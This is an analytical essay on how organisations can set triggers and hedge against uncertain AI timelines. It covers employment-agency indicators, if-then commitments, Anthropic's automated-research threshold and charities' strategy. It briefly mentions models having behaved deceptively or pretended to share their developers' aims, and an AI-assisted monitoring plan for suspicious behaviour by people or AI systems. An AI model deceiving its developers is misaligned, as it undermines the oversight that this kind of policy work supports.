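Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners who assume late arrival should reconsider if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Each trigger has an indicator and a level, but an agency that adopted them would still have to decide who checks and what happens when one is met. It would also have to define "substantially", because otherwise two officials could reasonably disagree about whether the same laboratory had passed 50%.

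A public employment agency that pays benefits and arranges retraining could do better with its own figures. It could compare new benefit claims from office workers over the last three months with those from the same months a year earlier. It would then subtract the percentage change in everyone else's claims to remove much of the effect of an ordinary recession. If office workers' claims are up 14% and other claims are up 4%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

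The agency can use its records to help set the trigger level. Suppose the gap normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the agency checks every quarter and acts when the gap reaches 5 points, chance alone will set off the trigger in about one check in six. If it waits until the gap reaches 10 points, chance alone will set off the trigger about once in 11 years.

The organisation also has to know whether the trigger leaves enough time to prepare. Suppose payments will run late once office claims are 50% above normal. If other claims stay level and the gap between the two widens by 4 points a month, it will pass the 10-point trigger after two and a half months and reach 50 points ten months later. A three-month average runs about a month behind a steady rise, and a quarterly check can add up to three more months of delay, which leaves at least six months to prepare.

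Six months is long enough to call in reserve staff, but perhaps not to invite bids for new training courses, which might take nine months. The agency should therefore sign standby contracts now with colleges that can open places within two months. If the gap widened by 10 points a month instead, the ten months of warning would shrink to four, and the delays could use up all four. The agency needs an earlier signal for that case, such as the advance notice of mass layoffs that many countries require from large employers.

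| | Early trigger | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Office jobs in employers' layoff notices | Gap between office claims and other claims |
| Level | Twice the five-year average in any month | 10 points |
| Owner | Head of statistics, who checks monthly | Head of operations, who checks quarterly |
| Prepared action | Call in reserve staff | Open the standby courses and request emergency funds |
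| When to stop | Two months below the level | Two quarters below 5 points |
| Review of the trigger | Every six months | Every six months |

The agency doesn't have to prove that AI caused the layoffs before it pays anyone, which helps because companies often misreport their reasons. It will need to consider AI when it chooses the courses, so that it doesn't train clerks for work that AI is about to take over. The table includes a row on when to stop because the officials who ran the 1976 vaccination programme had no such criteria.

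### If-then commitments

AI companies have used triggers for dangerous capabilities since 2023. In an *if-then commitment*, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards aren't ready. Karnofsky explained the idea for a general audience in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped to develop it with METR in 2023, and credits the name to another paper.

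Karnofsky's main example is a model that could guide someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. The commitment might apply if a person with $50,000, six months and no deep expertise would have more than a 10% chance of success with the model's help. The developer could then release the model only in ways that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists were highly unlikely to steal it.

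People who disagree about timelines can support the same commitment. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards then too, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the company to pay for little more than tests.

The tests are the weak point. Evaluators can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they use substitutes such as laboratory tasks with harmless microbes or, more often, written questions. A quiz can rule out the danger, because a model that fails easy biology questions would probably be little help to someone building a weapon, but a pass doesn't confirm that the model is dangerous. Companies can allow for this by introducing the safeguards when a model gets close to the threshold, without waiting for proof that it has crossed it.

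Karnofsky also warns that voluntary promises won't stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that if-then commitments don't suit harms that build up through many small incidents. Job losses usually build up this way, so the employment agency's triggers use observed layoffs instead of a list of things AI can do.

In February, Anthropic (2026) reviewed how its policy had worked. It had introduced stricter safeguards against weapons advice in May 2025, because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. The company says the policy pushed staff to develop better filters. But it found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests, but that didn't prove they were dangerous, and a large laboratory trial didn't settle the question either. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they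 finish.

Karnofsky adds that a harsh consequence can distort the judgement that triggers it. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had reached the next level could have obliged Anthropic to stop developing AI while competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that the models hadn't reached it, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. In February Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in continuing, gave up the implied promise to pause before anything had triggered a pause. Pausing was the most expensive action in its policy. Anyone relying on voluntary commitments should expect this kind of reversal, even if Karnofsky is right that the old promise was doing harm.

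### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. The company would meet it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet it if it observed or expected the pace of progress to double, but only if automated research was a plausible cause of much of the increase and the trend seemed likely to bring even greater acceleration.

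Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If the combined effect of more computing power and better methods normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. The pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest it has sustained without that help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic (2026) clarified this definition in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear. Organisations should ask outsiders to check their triggers for such problems before the triggers matter.

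Even a precise definition left room for doubt. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold in July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 means growth of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart.

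On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. The next day, in an amended securities filing, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

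There is good reason to let an expectation count, because test results show how fast research was going some months ago. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. Some of the security work attached to the threshold may take years, so it would be too late to start once a doubling was visible.

But outsiders can't check an expectation. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't name the future models or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects. METR saw far more than the public did, but couldn't publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because the company had redacted them. An organisation that uses a forecast as a trigger should publish a number and a date, so that others can later check whether it was right.

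Anthropic's commitments on meeting the threshold are also limited, and none requires it to slow down. The company plans to record all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It will also pursue ambitious security research, examine its models for dangerous tendencies and publish reports that outside experts review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these among the commitments that apply whatever Anthropic's competitors do. The company had already launched the security research by April. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as protection against the best-equipped foreign governments, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

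### Why earlier milestones changed so little

Sarma and colleagues warn against using indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams, mastered tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years, and gained users remarkably quickly, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They explain that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and that people can't foresee the circumstances in which they will have to respond.

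*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that companies should pause AI development today. It imagines a commitment made in 2020 to pause if models behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims, which models have now done or come close to doing. The imagined commitment is too convenient, since its author chose the conditions after seeing what AI had done. But people do get used to each new ability and raise the level that would worry them, and a written trigger makes this harder to do unnoticed.

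Most of the old milestones changed little because nobody had attached an action to them. In 2020, for example, no ministry had decided that a named official would hire 20 specialists if AI passed a bar examination. Anthropic did attach an action to a threshold, and carried it out in May 2025 despite ambiguous evidence. This is only one company following its own policy, but together with the abandoned promise to pause, it suggests that organisations will carry out the actions they have prepared unless doing so would hurt them too much.

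A trigger should therefore start something cheap or force a decision by a certain date, and leave large, irreversible commitments to the people accountable for them. This is close to the recommendation of Sarma and colleagues, who want explicit triggers for reassessment despite their doubts about trip wires. Reassessment can easily become an excuse for delay, so a board that decides not to act should have to write down why, and what would change its mind.

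### Planning for four futures

Writing in One Useful Thing in 2024, Wharton business school professor Ethan Mollick advised organisations to plan for several futures instead of choosing an official one. He listed four: AI stops improving, improves steadily, improves exponentially or reaches AGI. He thought that talk of superintelligence discouraged planning, because neither believers nor sceptics could see anything useful to plan. Yet firms faced years of disruption just from learning to use the AI they already had.

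AI has not stopped improving since then, but it could still do so. An insurer could compare some of its options like this:

| Option | AI stops improving | AI improves steadily | AI improves exponentially | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test new models on closed claims | Useful | Useful | Very useful | Useful at first |
| Keep training a few new handlers | Useful | Useful | Some salaries wasted | Most salaries wasted |
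| Sign a ten-year contract for one AI system | Few savings | Stuck with an ageing system | Stuck with an obsolete system | Contract nearly worthless |
| Dismiss most handlers now | Serious staff shortage | Serious staff shortage | Shortage for a few years | Money saved |

The exercise quickly exposes bad ideas such as the ten-year contract, which is a poor choice in every column, including those in which AI does best. The exercise can't show how much to spend on each of the other options, because that depends on how likely each column is. Mollick also suggested letting an AI model do most of the scenario planning. This saves time, but he describes the method as partly an exercise in thinking about the future, and managers who skip the thinking may get little from the resulting document.

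### Dividing effort between early and late arrival

Charities and research funders face a harder version of this choice, because a project that suits an early arrival of superhuman AI may be useless if it arrives late, and vice versa. Ord, whose essay for Forethought defends slow projects, thinks that people already working on AI risk may be neglecting them. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later it has more than 10,000 members. AI governance was hardly a field when Ord first heard of it ten years ago, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. If the people who started these projects had considered only what they could achieve in the first three years, they would probably have done something else. Both examples are successes, however, and the essay doesn't count the slow projects that failed.

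One reply is that people should work on the future in which they can make the most difference, even if it isn't the likeliest. Many who expect AGI soon use this argument for concentrating on early arrival, but it can also support the opposite choice. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* treats a disastrous AI race as the most likely outcome but sees little chance of affecting it, and so favours putting effort into the less likely futures in which people survive. The principle is sound, but it doesn't favour either date without an estimate of how much difference the work would make.

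A simple formula combines the two considerations. Suppose each doubling of spending on a future achieves the same additional good there. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival, and *w* how much more that good matters if arrival is early than if it is late. The best share to spend on early arrival is then

*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

With Ord's one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, the share is 20% if the work matters equally whether AI arrives early or late (*w* = 1). If the work matters three times as much when AI arrives early, perhaps because fewer people will have had time to help, the share rises to 43%.

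The formula applies to all funders' combined spending, not to each organisation's. Suppose funders together spend $100 million a year, of which $43 million should go to preparing for early arrival and $57 million to preparing for late arrival. If the others already spend $60 million on early arrival and $30 million on late, a charity with the remaining $10 million should put all of it into late arrival. It can therefore make sense for a single charity to specialise, but it needs to know how the others divide their spending. Ord says he isn't sure what the current division is.

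### 80,000 Hours' bet on AGI

In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, said it would put its new effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, while keeping its existing material online. Its reasons were the seriousness of the risks and the shortage of people working on them. In one published version of the announcement, it called it plausible that companies will develop AGI "within the next decade", while the version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025 has "by 2030". The charity apparently thought either was soon enough to justify the change, which it acknowledged was a bet that might fail.

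Some readers thought the change might be justified but disliked how the charity had made it. The forum post *80000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* objected to a lack of transparency and consultation, and noted that roughly 80% of new podcasts and other content would concern AGI. Critics also feared that the charity would lose readers who cared about other causes, and that its reputation would suffer for years if AI progress levelled off. That harm could last because a reputation for broad advice takes a long time to rebuild.

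80,000 Hours limited the damage a false alarm would do. Binksmith, a member of its staff, replied that its career guide and planning template should remain useful whichever cause a reader prefers. Leaving the old material online took little effort and kept open the option of returning to broader work, though the material will gradually go out of date.

AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which makes the bet look better than it did in March 2025. But AGI, as the charity's critics would define it, may still not arrive by 2030. In case it doesn't, a forum user called untanglerfish proposed that the charity publicly promise to return to its broader work if yearly investment in AI fell below a stated amount, or if models failed to reach a stated score by 2030.

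This is a good idea, but investment is a poor indicator. It could collapse because companies had borrowed too much, as it did in telecoms in 2002, while the technology kept improving. It could also stay high because each company feared its rivals. A test score is better evidence of what AI can do, but AI has beaten so many tests years early that a score chosen in 2025 would probably have been too easy. The charity could instead publish a list of whole jobs now and ask an independent evaluator to judge in 2030 whether AI can do them.
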